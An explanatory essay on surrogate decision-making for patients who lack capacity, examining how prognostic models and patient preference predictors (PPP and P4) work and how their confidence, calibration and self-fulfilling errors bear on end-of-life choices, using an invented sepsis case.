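# Confident Clinical Predictions and the People Who Decide: Burden, Responsibility and Deliberation among Surrogates and Clinicians

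## Deciding for patients who cannot decide, and the models that advise

An adult patient normally decides whether to accept a medical treatment. This requires decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand the choice, weigh it and communicate an answer. Coma, sedation, delirium (acute confusion) and dementia can remove that ability, and a surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide for the patient. Some patients name their surrogate beforehand. If they have not, the law in many places determines who the surrogate is. *What Counts as a Surrogate Decision?* (Levi, Dimmock and colleagues, 2023) describes the surrogate's task as speaking for the patient and representing the patient's values, goals and wishes.

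Surrogates rarely decide alone. Clinicians judge whether the patient has capacity, estimate the outlook and propose treatments. Researchers have built computer models for two parts of this work: prognostic models estimate what will happen to the patient, such as death or recovery, and preference predictors estimate which treatment the patient would have wanted. A confident prediction of either kind might ease the distress of surrogates and clinicians, but it might also lead them to stop thinking the decision through themselves. Both effects depend on what surrogates have to do, how well they do it unaided, and what the models compute.

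### How often someone else decides

Estimates of how many patients lack capacity depend on how thoroughly patients are assessed. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 23 studies from medical settings and estimated that 34% of patients lacked capacity (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%). Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, counted only how often hospital staff assessed capacity in their routine work. Among 892 inpatients with an average age of 83, staff assessed 140 (16%), and they found capacity lacking in 124 of the 203 assessments they made. Lepping and colleagues think clinicians probably overestimate capacity, which would explain part of the gap. Capacity also depends on the decision, so a patient who can say where she wants to live may be unable to weigh the risks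 of an operation. Of the assessments that Gan and colleagues counted, 48% concerned discharge plans and 29% concerned treatment.

In intensive care, surrogates usually decide for patients, especially about life-sustaining treatment. *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units* (2022) covers 7,966 patients from 2015 and 2016. Doctors limited life-sustaining treatment for 967 of them, withdrawing it in 556 cases and withholding it in 411. Of these 967 patients, only 12.9% had the capacity to make their own treatment decisions, and 28.6% had an advance directive recording their treatment wishes. 22.3% left the unit alive.

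Most surrogates are close family. Of the 748 surrogates in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (2023), 72% were the patient's spouse or child and 73% were women. Their mean age was 56, and half had made decisions for someone else before. One third of the patients died in the intensive care unit, and 92% of those deaths followed a decision to limit life support.

Relatives who decide for a patient do not always see themselves as making a choice. Levi and colleagues interviewed spokespersons of seriously ill patients and compared each account with the research team's judgement. In 91 of the 109 completed cases the two agreed, either that a surrogate had made a decision (50 cases) or that the patient had died without one (41). In 15 cases the spokesperson reported a decision that the team did not recognise as one, and in three the team saw a decision where the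 spokesperson saw none. One woman in their research had told doctors to go ahead with a heart transplant for her husband but did not regard this as a decision, because she saw no real alternative. The team itself disagreed about spokespersons who simply pass on what the patient once said. Some members considered them messengers, no different from someone who hands over a document, while others considered this the purest form of surrogate decision-making. The same doubt is bound to arise about a relative who passes on a computer's estimate of what the patient would have said.

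### Two standards

Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. The usual justification is that respecting the patient's former autonomy means deciding by the values they held when last able to decide. The best-interests standard instead has the surrogate choose what most benefits the patient. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) gives the traditional rule that surrogates use best interests when nobody knows the patient's preferences. Legal systems differ. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the general test, but decision-makers must consider the person's past wishes and values.

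In practice, surrogates mix the two. Levi and colleagues point out that people sometimes do what they think will best promote the patient's values even when they believe the patient would have chosen otherwise. People also disagree about whether the family's well-being should count. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, note that the family's well-being may conflict with the patient's wishes less often than expected, since most people care about their family and would want that concern to shape their treatment.

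How much a preference predictor can contribute depends on the standard the surrogate follows. An estimate of what the patient would have wanted is directly relevant to substituted judgment, but it is at most one consideration among several when the surrogate decides by best interests. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), an interview study with 26 experienced surrogates, five participants would not use such a predictor because they had decided by the patient's best interests.

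### How well surrogates predict

Researchers test surrogates' accuracy with hypothetical cases. A patient who still has capacity reads a short scenario, such as a severe stroke with little chance of waking, and states whether they would want a given treatment. The surrogate reads the same scenario separately and predicts the patient's answer. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the patient's answers.

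Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed treatment wishes.

The 68% figure is an average, but it has since been cited often in the debate, and not always carefully. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, for example, treats it as a level that surrogates rarely exceed. A later tally in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) puts the median across studies at 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the scenario. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, it ranged from 17% in one scenario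 to 97% in another.

Whether prior conversations make surrogates more accurate remains contested. A 1994 study of 50 pairs, from the same tally, linked earlier discussion to a 29% gain in accuracy. The pooled data of Shalowitz and colleagues show no such gain, and the research gathered in *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they do not know. The larger body of evidence deserves more weight, and it implies that talking may raise a surrogate's confidence more than it raises accuracy.

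The percentage of a surrogate's answers that match the patient's means little unless we know how people answer in general. The same limit applies to preference predictors, because developers test them in the same way. If a share *p* of the population wants a treatment, anyone who always guesses the majority answer scores the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Where 70% want resuscitation, answering "yes" for everybody scores 70% without any knowledge of the individual. Scenarios on which people divide evenly are therefore the real test of a surrogate. Earp and colleagues observe that surrogates do only slightly better than chance where the medically better course is unclear.

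The other limit is that predictions are tested against healthy people's answers to imagined cases, which stand in for what a gravely ill person would want. In a real case, nobody can check what the patient would want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. There may be no record of what the patient thought. The patient cannot confirm the answer now, and never will if treatment stops and they die. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so a later answer may not match the earlier one. They recommend comparing all methods, human and computational, on the same hypothetical scenarios, and where possible also studying people shortly before they lose capacity. This seems the best available approach, though it still measures agreement with a substitute for what the patient would want.

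### What will happen, and what she would want

An invented case shows the difference between the two kinds of model. Mrs Hallam, a widow of 74, has pneumonia that has led to sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. She is sedated on a ventilator, and on the sixth day her kidneys are failing. She will almost certainly die within days without dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood in place of the kidneys, but with it she might recover, perhaps with lasting disability. She has no advance directive and never named a surrogate, so the decision falls to her two children. Her daughter Ruth remembers her saying that a neighbour's life on dialysis was no way to live. Her son Martin remembers that she accepted every treatment she was offered when she had breast cancer.

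The children receive predictions from two models. The prognostic model gives a 90% probability that their mother, Mrs Hallam, will die in hospital even with dialysis, and the preference predictor gives a 90% probability that she would refuse dialysis in her present condition. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* (2022), 45 of the 118 critically ill patients (38%) died in hospital, so the prognosis places Mrs Hallam among the sickest patients on a typical unit.

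The two numbers look alike, but one is an estimate of Mrs Hallam's risk of death and the other is an estimate of what she would want. A 90% risk of death leaves a 10% chance of survival, and people differ about whether that chance is worth weeks on machines. Some would gladly take it, while others would refuse at far better odds. Medical data about her kidneys cannot show which she would choose, nor does an excellent estimate of her wishes help predict whether she will live.

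The preference estimate nevertheless depends on the prognosis. Earp and colleagues (2026) imagine a grandfather whose wishes about treatment apply if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery. Many real preferences are conditional in this way, so a preference predictor needs a description of the patient's situation, including the outlook, to be useful. If the prognosis of 90% is wrong and Mrs Hallam's true risk is 50%, the preference output may be accurate only for a situation she is not in. The error in the forecast would then affect the estimate of her wishes without being noticed, and the children would see two outputs that appear to agree.

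### From patient data to a prognosis

Intensive care units have long used severity scores to make such forecasts. SAPS III, for example, assigns points for age, existing illnesses, the reason for admission and early measurements such as blood pressure, and a formula converts the total into a probability of death in hospital. These scores need structured data, so somebody has to enter each value in its field.

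Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can work from ordinary clinical prose. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a note on a cancer patient's condition at discharge from hospital. The models were instructed to answer "POSITIVE" if the patient would probably survive beyond the next 90 days and "NEGATIVE" if not. In the simplest version, they received only the note and this instruction. In other versions, the researchers first supplied notes on earlier patients as examples. Examples from similar patients made the models predict death less often but did not make the predictions better.

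This result should concern families, because a change in how engineers set up the model made its outputs more optimistic but no more accurate, and nobody who saw only the final word could have noticed. The output is also a bare label, so it looks the same for a patient who is almost certain to die and for a borderline case. The patients in the experiment had cancer and were leaving hospital, so the results may not apply to someone on a ventilator, like Mrs Hallam.

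### From data to a preference: the PPP and the P4

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea of the Patient Preference Predictor, or PPP. As Earp and colleagues describe it in their 2024 article, building a PPP begins with a large survey of the general population. Participants state which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations and give details such as age, gender and insurance status. Statisticians then build an algorithm from the correlations between these characteristics and the stated preferences. When a patient loses capacity, staff enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the algorithm returns the likely preference with a level of confidence. In Mrs Hallam's case, an output of 90% would mean roughly that nine in ten people with her profile said they would refuse dialysis in such a condition.

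Critics object that the PPP relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Even if it predicted patients' choices more accurately than relatives do, it would base its predictions on what other people want and ignore the patient's own reasons. Ruth and Martin, for example, might well object that their mother was not a typical 74-year-old widow.

The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is the answer that Earp and colleagues proposed to this objection. It would start from a general language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, special body of text, so that it keeps its command of language while its outputs shift towards that text. Here the text would come from or describe the individual patient. Possible sources include:

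- emails, blog posts and social media activity;
- past treatment decisions in health records, and transcripts of conversations with doctors;
- answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, given while the person still had capacity;
- choice experiments, perhaps in the form of a game, that make people trade one good against another;
- what relatives report about the patient's wishes.

Ideally the patient would consent in advance to the use of this material; otherwise the surrogate would. Developers could give medical sources more influence than, say, a shopping history by training the model on them more often. Clinicians and relatives could then question the model about the current situation. Its designers want it to estimate which treatment the patient would prefer, how the patient would want the decision made (for example, how much say the family should have), and how certain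 and how strong those preferences are. It might also produce a reason that people can check. In one illustration that Earp and colleagues cite, the model points to an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. Relatives can read the email and judge how much weight to give it, though it is not decisive.

The PPP and the P4 could give opposite answers about the same person. Most women of Mrs Hallam's age might refuse dialysis, while her own letters and earlier treatment choices suggest she would accept it. Which to believe would depend on how much relevant material there is, and critics of the P4 focus most on this point. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) presents a dilemma that is a serious objection in Mrs Hallam's case. Her children could simply read anything she had written clearly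 about dialysis, and it is hard to see what the model could extract if she wrote only about her garden. Defenders have to reply that many cases fall between these two, with many scattered and indirect clues that no relative could collect or weigh. Whether a model can do so is an empirical question. Critics also fear that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data, which would make it in effect a PPP. Earp and colleagues concede (2026) that only testing will show how far this happens.

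A less obvious difficulty is choosing what a model should learn to predict. A BMJ blog post recounts how a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists met this problem early in their attempt to build a predictor for resuscitation decisions. Hospital records show which resuscitation status a patient had, but not necessarily which one the patient would have wanted. A model that learns from such records may reproduce what doctors and families decided, including the errors that a preference predictor is meant to correct. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* adds that records often document the preferences of marginalised patients poorly, so the errors would not affect all patients equally.

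### Early results

Starke and colleagues published the first machine-learning version of the PPP in *NEJM AI* (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). They trained three models on answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. Each model predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, another used data that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until each fifth had served as the test. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

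The comparison with partners is the strongest part of this result, because models and partners were tested on the same question about the same people. Comparing the 70.6% with the 68% reported by Shalowitz and colleagues is much weaker, because the scenarios differ. The 70.6% should also be compared with the share of participants who wanted resuscitation, for the reason given above. A wish about resuscitation is also quite different from a wish about dialysis on day six of sepsis.

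Language models have reached similar accuracy with a different method. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, now several generations old, a sample of a patient's answers in a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between treatments with different features. GPT-4 then predicted the remaining answers with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the options differed more clearly, which suggests that it helps least when the choice is close.

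The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* mentions a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns a person's priorities through structured scenarios. Matching the answers of someone who has just trained the system is easier than matching the wishes of a patient who can no longer speak. In a related study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people took part in four workshops where they trained a prototype to act as their own proxy, so that the researchers could learn what people would ask of such a system.

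### Little use in real decisions

Prognostic tools are further into clinical use than preference predictors. The National Academies' webinar series *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026) lists, among the systems now entering care, tools that help health systems identify patients who might benefit from earlier palliative care, which aims at comfort and support in serious illness. Such a tool prompts a conversation but does not address whether a particular patient should start dialysis.

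Preference predictors remain research projects. Earp and colleagues stated in 2026 that nobody had completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their P4 proposal, and the Singapore group describes its system as a proof of concept. A project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, was still in what its lead researcher called the conceptual phase when the news feature *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* described it. The researcher plans to test models on past records and aims for accuracy of about two thirds. He or she can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says that the model was right. This excludes everyone who died after treatment stopped, the patients for whom a mistake would have mattered most.

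Most evidence on how surrogates would respond to a preference predictor therefore comes from people asked to imagine one. In the interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 supported the idea. Participants also raised several worries, including that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care or that it might be biased against minority groups. They held that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

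## What a model's confidence says, and what it does not

Ruth and Martin have two model outputs of 90%, one for their mother's death and one for her refusal of dialysis. Model confidence is the certainty expressed or implied in an output. It can reach a family as a probability like these, as a label such as "high risk", or through the wording of a sentence. A confident output can still be unreliable. The number alone does not show whether predictions of 90% come true nine times in ten, how well the model does across all patients, or how much the estimate would change if someone rebuilt the model. Confident wording may not even match the number it is based on.

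### A high probability may be a wrong one

A probability of 90% describes a group. It is well calibrated if about 90% of the patients who receive it die. If the hospital looked back at 100 earlier patients with this output and found that only 70 had died, the model would be confident but badly calibrated, and a better estimate of Mrs Hallam's risk would be nearer 70%. A model can also be calibrated without being confident. On a unit where 38% of patients die in hospital, a model that gave every patient a 38% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but Ruth and Martin would learn nothing specific about their mother from it.

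A model with high overall accuracy can still give the wrong probabilities. Researchers usually report discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have a perfect AUC even if all its probabilities are far too high. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis* (2026), a review of models for a parasitic disease, gives the example of an estimated risk of 20% where the true risk is 2%. Similarly, a model might correctly place Mrs Hallam among the sickest patients on her unit and still estimate her risk at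 90% when it is really 60%.

Ranking patients by risk helps a hospital decide whom to see first, but a family deciding about one patient needs the probability to be right. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (2026) therefore advises clinicians who counsel individuals to insist on excellent calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says that studies report discrimination more often than calibration, and warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment.

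### How far the number could move

Most clinical prediction models give a single figure with no interval around it, as *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) points out. One way to obtain an interval is to build the model many times by the same procedure and collect the estimates that the different versions give for one patient. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures the spread as the distance between two quantiles of these estimates:

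width = Q(97.5%) − Q(2.5%)

This is the range that remains after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of the estimates. Mrs Hallam's children would see "90%" whether her range ran from 0.87 to 0.93, a width of 0.06, or from 0.55 to 0.97, a width of 0.42. The difference matters most when a hospital ties an action to a threshold. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023) describes a person whose risk is above the treatment threshold in one model and below it in many others, although developers could have built any of them from samples of the same population.

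A narrow interval doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right either, because rebuilding a model on the same records repeats their flaws. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) separates the uncertainty caused by having too few patients from the uncertainty caused by developers' choices, differences in measurement and differences between populations. The researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With more training data, the uncertainty from small samples shrank considerably, but the other kinds remained large, even among models that performed well for the population. Those other kinds usually don't show up in a single study, so an interval from one study is probably too narrow. Even when an estimate is precise, a narrow interval around 50% means the outcome is about as likely to happen as not.

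The wording of a prediction also matters. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate patients' chances on a scale that tied phrases to numbers. A "trivial chance" meant up to 1%, a "small chance" more than 5% and up to 10%, and a "good chance" more than 25% and up to 50%. On this scale Mrs Hallam's 10% chance of survival is small, and a patient with a "good chance" still has no better than even odds. Few families are given such a scale. A chatbot that writes "your mother would not have wanted this" gives no probability at all, and displayed confidence can affect how readily people follow an output.

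### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Checking calibration or accuracy means comparing predictions with what happened. In intensive care this comparison can be unreliable, because doctors and families act on the prognosis. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call a prediction self-fulfilling when people act on it and their actions bring about the predicted outcome.

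An invented example shows how withdrawing treatment distorts the record. A model flags 100 comatose patients as almost certain to do badly. Fifteen of them would recover if treatment continued, but nobody knows which. Doctors and families withdraw life-sustaining treatment from 80 of the 100, regardless of their prospects, so these 80 include 12 of the 15 who would have recovered. All 80 die. Of the 20 who stay on treatment, 3 recover and 17 do badly.

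| | Would recover if treated | Would do badly anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment withdrawn | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Treatment continued | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The hospital's records now show 97 bad outcomes among the 100 flagged patients, because 80 died after withdrawal and 17 did badly on treatment. If the model had given each patient a 97% risk of a bad outcome, it would look perfectly calibrated. But if all 100 had been treated, 85 would have had bad outcomes. An auditor would count the 3 patients who did well as mistakes, but miss the 12 who died after withdrawal and would have done well on treatment.

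In Mertens and colleagues' terms, the prophecy was "transformative" for the 12 patients whose outcome it changed. For the other 68 it was "operative", because it determined how they died, but they would have done badly anyway. Clinicians cannot tell the two groups apart afterwards, so the 80 deaths provide no evidence about the model's quality, even though it was right about the 68.

In this example, an auditor could still find the true rate by looking only at the 20 patients who stayed on treatment, since 3 of 20 is 15%. That works because withdrawal was unrelated to the patients' prospects. Real doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who look worst, so those who remain have better prospects than the whole group. The same problem affects the proposal in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have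 influenced. This would remove some false confirmations, but it would also shrink the data and leave it unrepresentative.

Hidden errors can also pass from one prognostic method to the next. Mertens and colleagues describe trials of a new test in which an older test still guides care. If the older test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and researchers count the death as a success for any new test that made the same prediction. If developers later train a machine-learning model on these records, it reproduces the old judgements. Clinicians also get lopsided feedback. When they are too hopeful, they see a patient survive with severe brain damage, but when they are too pessimistic and treatment stops, they see no sign of the error. Mertens and colleagues fear that this makes prognoses more pessimistic over time. They do not conclude that withdrawing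 treatment after a poor prognosis is wrong. Continuing treatment just to test a credible prediction could leave the patient with the outcome that everyone wants to avoid.

Monitoring a model after its introduction does not solve the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified case. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the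 model's discrimination stays good.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and remains so after doctors use it to choose treatments, it was useless for those choices. If using the model had changed how many patients died in some group, that group's death rate would have moved away from the prediction. A model that helps doctors rescue high-risk patients should therefore start to overestimate those patients' risk of death. The proofs assume one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, which is much simpler than an intensive care unit. However, their simulations also produced harmful self-fulfilling prophecies with treatment effects of ordinary size.

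*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives an example closer to Mrs Hallam's case. A hospital might deny ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

### What cardiac arrest studies show

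Researchers have studied the problem most closely in patients who remain comatose after cardiac arrest. Most deaths among these patients follow a decision to withdraw treatment, but clinicians in some countries rarely withdraw it, which allows a comparison.

In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest because they expected a poor neurological outcome. They matched as many of these patients as they could with patients from South Korean and Italian studies in which doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. The patients in each pair had a similar estimated probability of withdrawal and met the same number of the 2021 European guidelines' criteria for a poor prognosis, such as absent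 pupil reflexes or a severely abnormal recording of brain activity. They defined a good outcome as independence in basic daily activities after six months.

For patients who met at least two criteria, the pessimism was justified. None of the matched controls had a good outcome, nor did any other control patients who met two or more criteria. Lagebrant and colleagues therefore call the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy negligible in this group. That holds for good recovery but not for survival, because 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the Italian ones were alive at six months, all with severe disability. For some patients, then, withdrawal meant death rather than life with severe disability, and families differ about which is worse.

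The results differ when the prognosis is indeterminate, meaning that the patient meets at most one criterion. Lagebrant and colleagues report good outcomes in 0.3% of patients after withdrawal, against 18% of the matched Korean controls and 26% of the Italian ones. These percentages understate the contrast because their denominators include all matched patients, about half of whom met two or more criteria, and no control who did so recovered well. Among the remaining controls, 55 of 148 Korean patients (37%) and 43 of 94 Italian patients (46%) had a good outcome, although some of these controls had had too few tests to classify.

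We cannot conclude that 37% or 46% of the indeterminate patients whose treatment stopped would have recovered, because doctors may have had reasons for withdrawal that the matching missed, and the patients came from different countries and kinds of study. When the researchers weighted the controls to resemble the whole group of 497 more closely, they estimated that 17% to 18% of that group would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. Even this estimate is far above the recovery rate in the records. A model trained on those records without correction would predict that such patients almost never recover. The two European societies behind the criteria have published *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025*, so the criteria may have changed since the study.

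A newer German study supports the reassuring half of this result. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. Within the first week, 15 patients had two or more unfavourable findings, and one of them recovered well. By the second week, this patient had no unfavourable findings. Sixteen patients had two or more at that point, and none of them recovered well.

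The study also shows that finding no errors in a small group does not rule them out. None of the 20 tested patients who later did well had the most abnormal patterns of brain activity in the second week. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval is still consistent with such patterns in up to 17% of people who would recover. Goetze and colleagues also applied their statistical model to 30 patients whom they had excluded because treatment stopped early. The median predicted probability of a poor outcome was 99.9%. As they acknowledge, these patients' deaths cannot confirm that number. The patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly despite treatment, which is a good but indirect reason to believe most of the predictions.

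### What experts think the dead might have done

Elmer and colleagues instead asked 38 specialists about 1,431 patients from a single US hospital who had already died. Of these patients, 867 had died after withdrawal of life support for a poor neurological prognosis and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the second group because doctors might have held back some treatment there too. At least three specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

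| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts divided | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The paper's main finding is that 64% of these patients had some potential to recover, meaning that at least one expert gave them a chance of 1% or more. With a threshold of 10%, the share falls to 14%. So the study does not show that most of these patients would have lived, and it has no outcomes to test the estimates against. The experts did recognise good prospects in 30 patients who had recovered, without knowing how those cases had ended. For the patients who died, however, the experts knew the outcome, and their own experience comes from hospitals where treatment often stops early. Both facts could have made them too pessimistic.

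Experts fell on different sides of the 1% line in almost half the cases. Their median confidence rating in those cases was still "very confident", the same as when they agreed, though their ratings tended to be somewhat lower when they disagreed. A family that hears from one very confident specialist would have no hint that another, equally expert and nearly as sure, would have given a different answer.

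### Ten models that agree until it matters

Anyone who trains a prognostic model on such patients has to decide what to do with those who died after withdrawal, because nobody knows the outcome the model is supposed to learn. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) call this label indeterminacy, meaning that the correct label is unknowable and there is no principled reason to prefer one way of filling it in over the others. Of the 2,676 cardiac arrest patients in their data, 1,650 had no knowable outcome.

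They built ten models that differed only in how they handled these patients. For one model, they left the patients out. For another, they assumed that every withdrawal had been correct and recorded no chance of recovery. For a third, they gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient who had stayed on treatment. For several, they used the expert panel's estimates, such as the average or the most hopeful one. Each method rests on an assumption that is false or untestable. Leaving the patients out, for example, means assuming that they resemble those who stayed on treatment.

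The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. But for 323 of the patients with unknown outcomes (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. Clinicians often use 1% as the threshold for continuing life support, so the choice of model could change what they tell a family. For one patient, the model trained on the most hopeful expert estimates gave a chance above 70%, while the model that borrowed outcomes from similar patients gave less than 5%. For another patient, the second model gave the much higher chance.

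Developers can usually fix a badly calibrated model by adjusting its probabilities to match actual outcomes, but here they have no actual outcomes to use. The models also rank patients differently, with 74 patients in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another, so the disagreement is not just that some models predict worse outcomes overall. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something that people can check, such as how experts have judged similar cases, and telling users when those experts disagreed.

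The study covers one hospital and one condition, which is not the sepsis Mrs Hallam has. None of these studies measures how large the distortion is for sepsis models. But it can arise whenever doctors limit treatment because they expect a bad outcome, and in the study of surrogates' regret described earlier, 92% of deaths in intensive care followed a decision to limit life support. Ruth and Martin could reasonably ask how the developers of their mother's model handled such deaths.

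### Why a predicted preference is harder still to check

When treatment continues, doctors can check a prognosis against what happens. If Mrs Hallam has dialysis and survives, they learn something about the forecast that she would die. There is no comparable way to check a prediction of her preferences, because even her own later answer might differ from the one she would have given on day six.

Developers therefore have to test such predictions on other people. Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would use health records and social media to estimate the probability that a patient would consent to a treatment. Their example is a patient who can no longer speak because of brain cancer and might regain speech through risky surgery. The algorithm would learn from patients who faced a similar operation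 but could still communicate because their tumours lay elsewhere in the brain. Researchers could check its calibration on those patients, but they would have to assume that the result carries over to people who cannot speak. That is a considerable assumption for Mrs Hallam. Unlike her, people who discuss dialysis while awake can ask questions and change their minds as they learn more.

Even for patients who can speak, a recorded choice is not always a good guide to what they value. Lamanna and Byrne cite a study of prostate cancer in which the strongest predictor of a patient's treatment was the specialty of the doctor he saw. Patients of urologists mostly chose surgery, and patients of radiation oncologists mostly chose radiotherapy. An algorithm trained on these data would predict surgery with high confidence for a urologist's patient, and it would usually be right. Lamanna and Byrne assume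 that this prediction would mostly reflect the urologist's influence. Checking the algorithm's calibration against past choices would not reveal this, because the same influence shaped those choices.

### From a prediction to a decision

Even if both of Mrs Hallam's predictions are well calibrated, stable and honestly worded, they do not settle what her children should do. Lamanna and Byrne say of their own proposal that confidence that a person would choose a treatment does not show that the person should choose it. They imagine that patients who find medical information hard to understand more often choose a less effective treatment. An algorithm could predict this accurately, but if doctors followed the prediction, these patients would keep getting the worse treatment, and the new records would further raise the algorithm's confidence in its next prediction.

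Ruth and Martin can move from "she would refuse dialysis" to "do not start it" only if they accept that their mother's wishes should decide the matter, which is the standard of substituted judgment. They must also believe that the predicted refusal applies to her present situation and that she would have understood what she was refusing. Martin might accept the 90% and still object that his mother was thinking of her neighbour's years on dialysis, whereas the doctors are proposing a few weeks. Finally, they must agree that 90% is certain enough for a decision they cannot reverse.

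The step from "she will probably die" to "stop" needs a judgement of value. Assume that Mrs Hallam will certainly die without dialysis, that with it she survives with probability *p*, and that weeks of intensive treatment are a burden to her whether or not she survives. Let *V* be the value of survival to her and *C* the burden, measured on the same scale. Dialysis is then worthwhile for her if

*p* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *V* > *C* / *p*

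With a 10% chance of survival, surviving has to be worth more than ten times the burden. The prognostic model supplies *p*, but not *V*, which depends on how she sees life with a possible disability, or *C*, which depends on how much she would mind the treatment. Errors in *p* also affect the decision. In the example of the 100 comatose patients, the records suggest a 3% chance of recovery, so recovery would have to be worth more than 33 times the burden. At the true chance of 15%, the threshold would be only about seven times the burden.

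For the same reason, we should not be quick to fault the families in the cardiac arrest studies. Elmer and colleagues stress that surrogates can rightly choose withdrawal even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life or could not have tolerated more intensive care. Although a missed chance of recovery shows that the prognosis was too pessimistic, the decision may still have been right.

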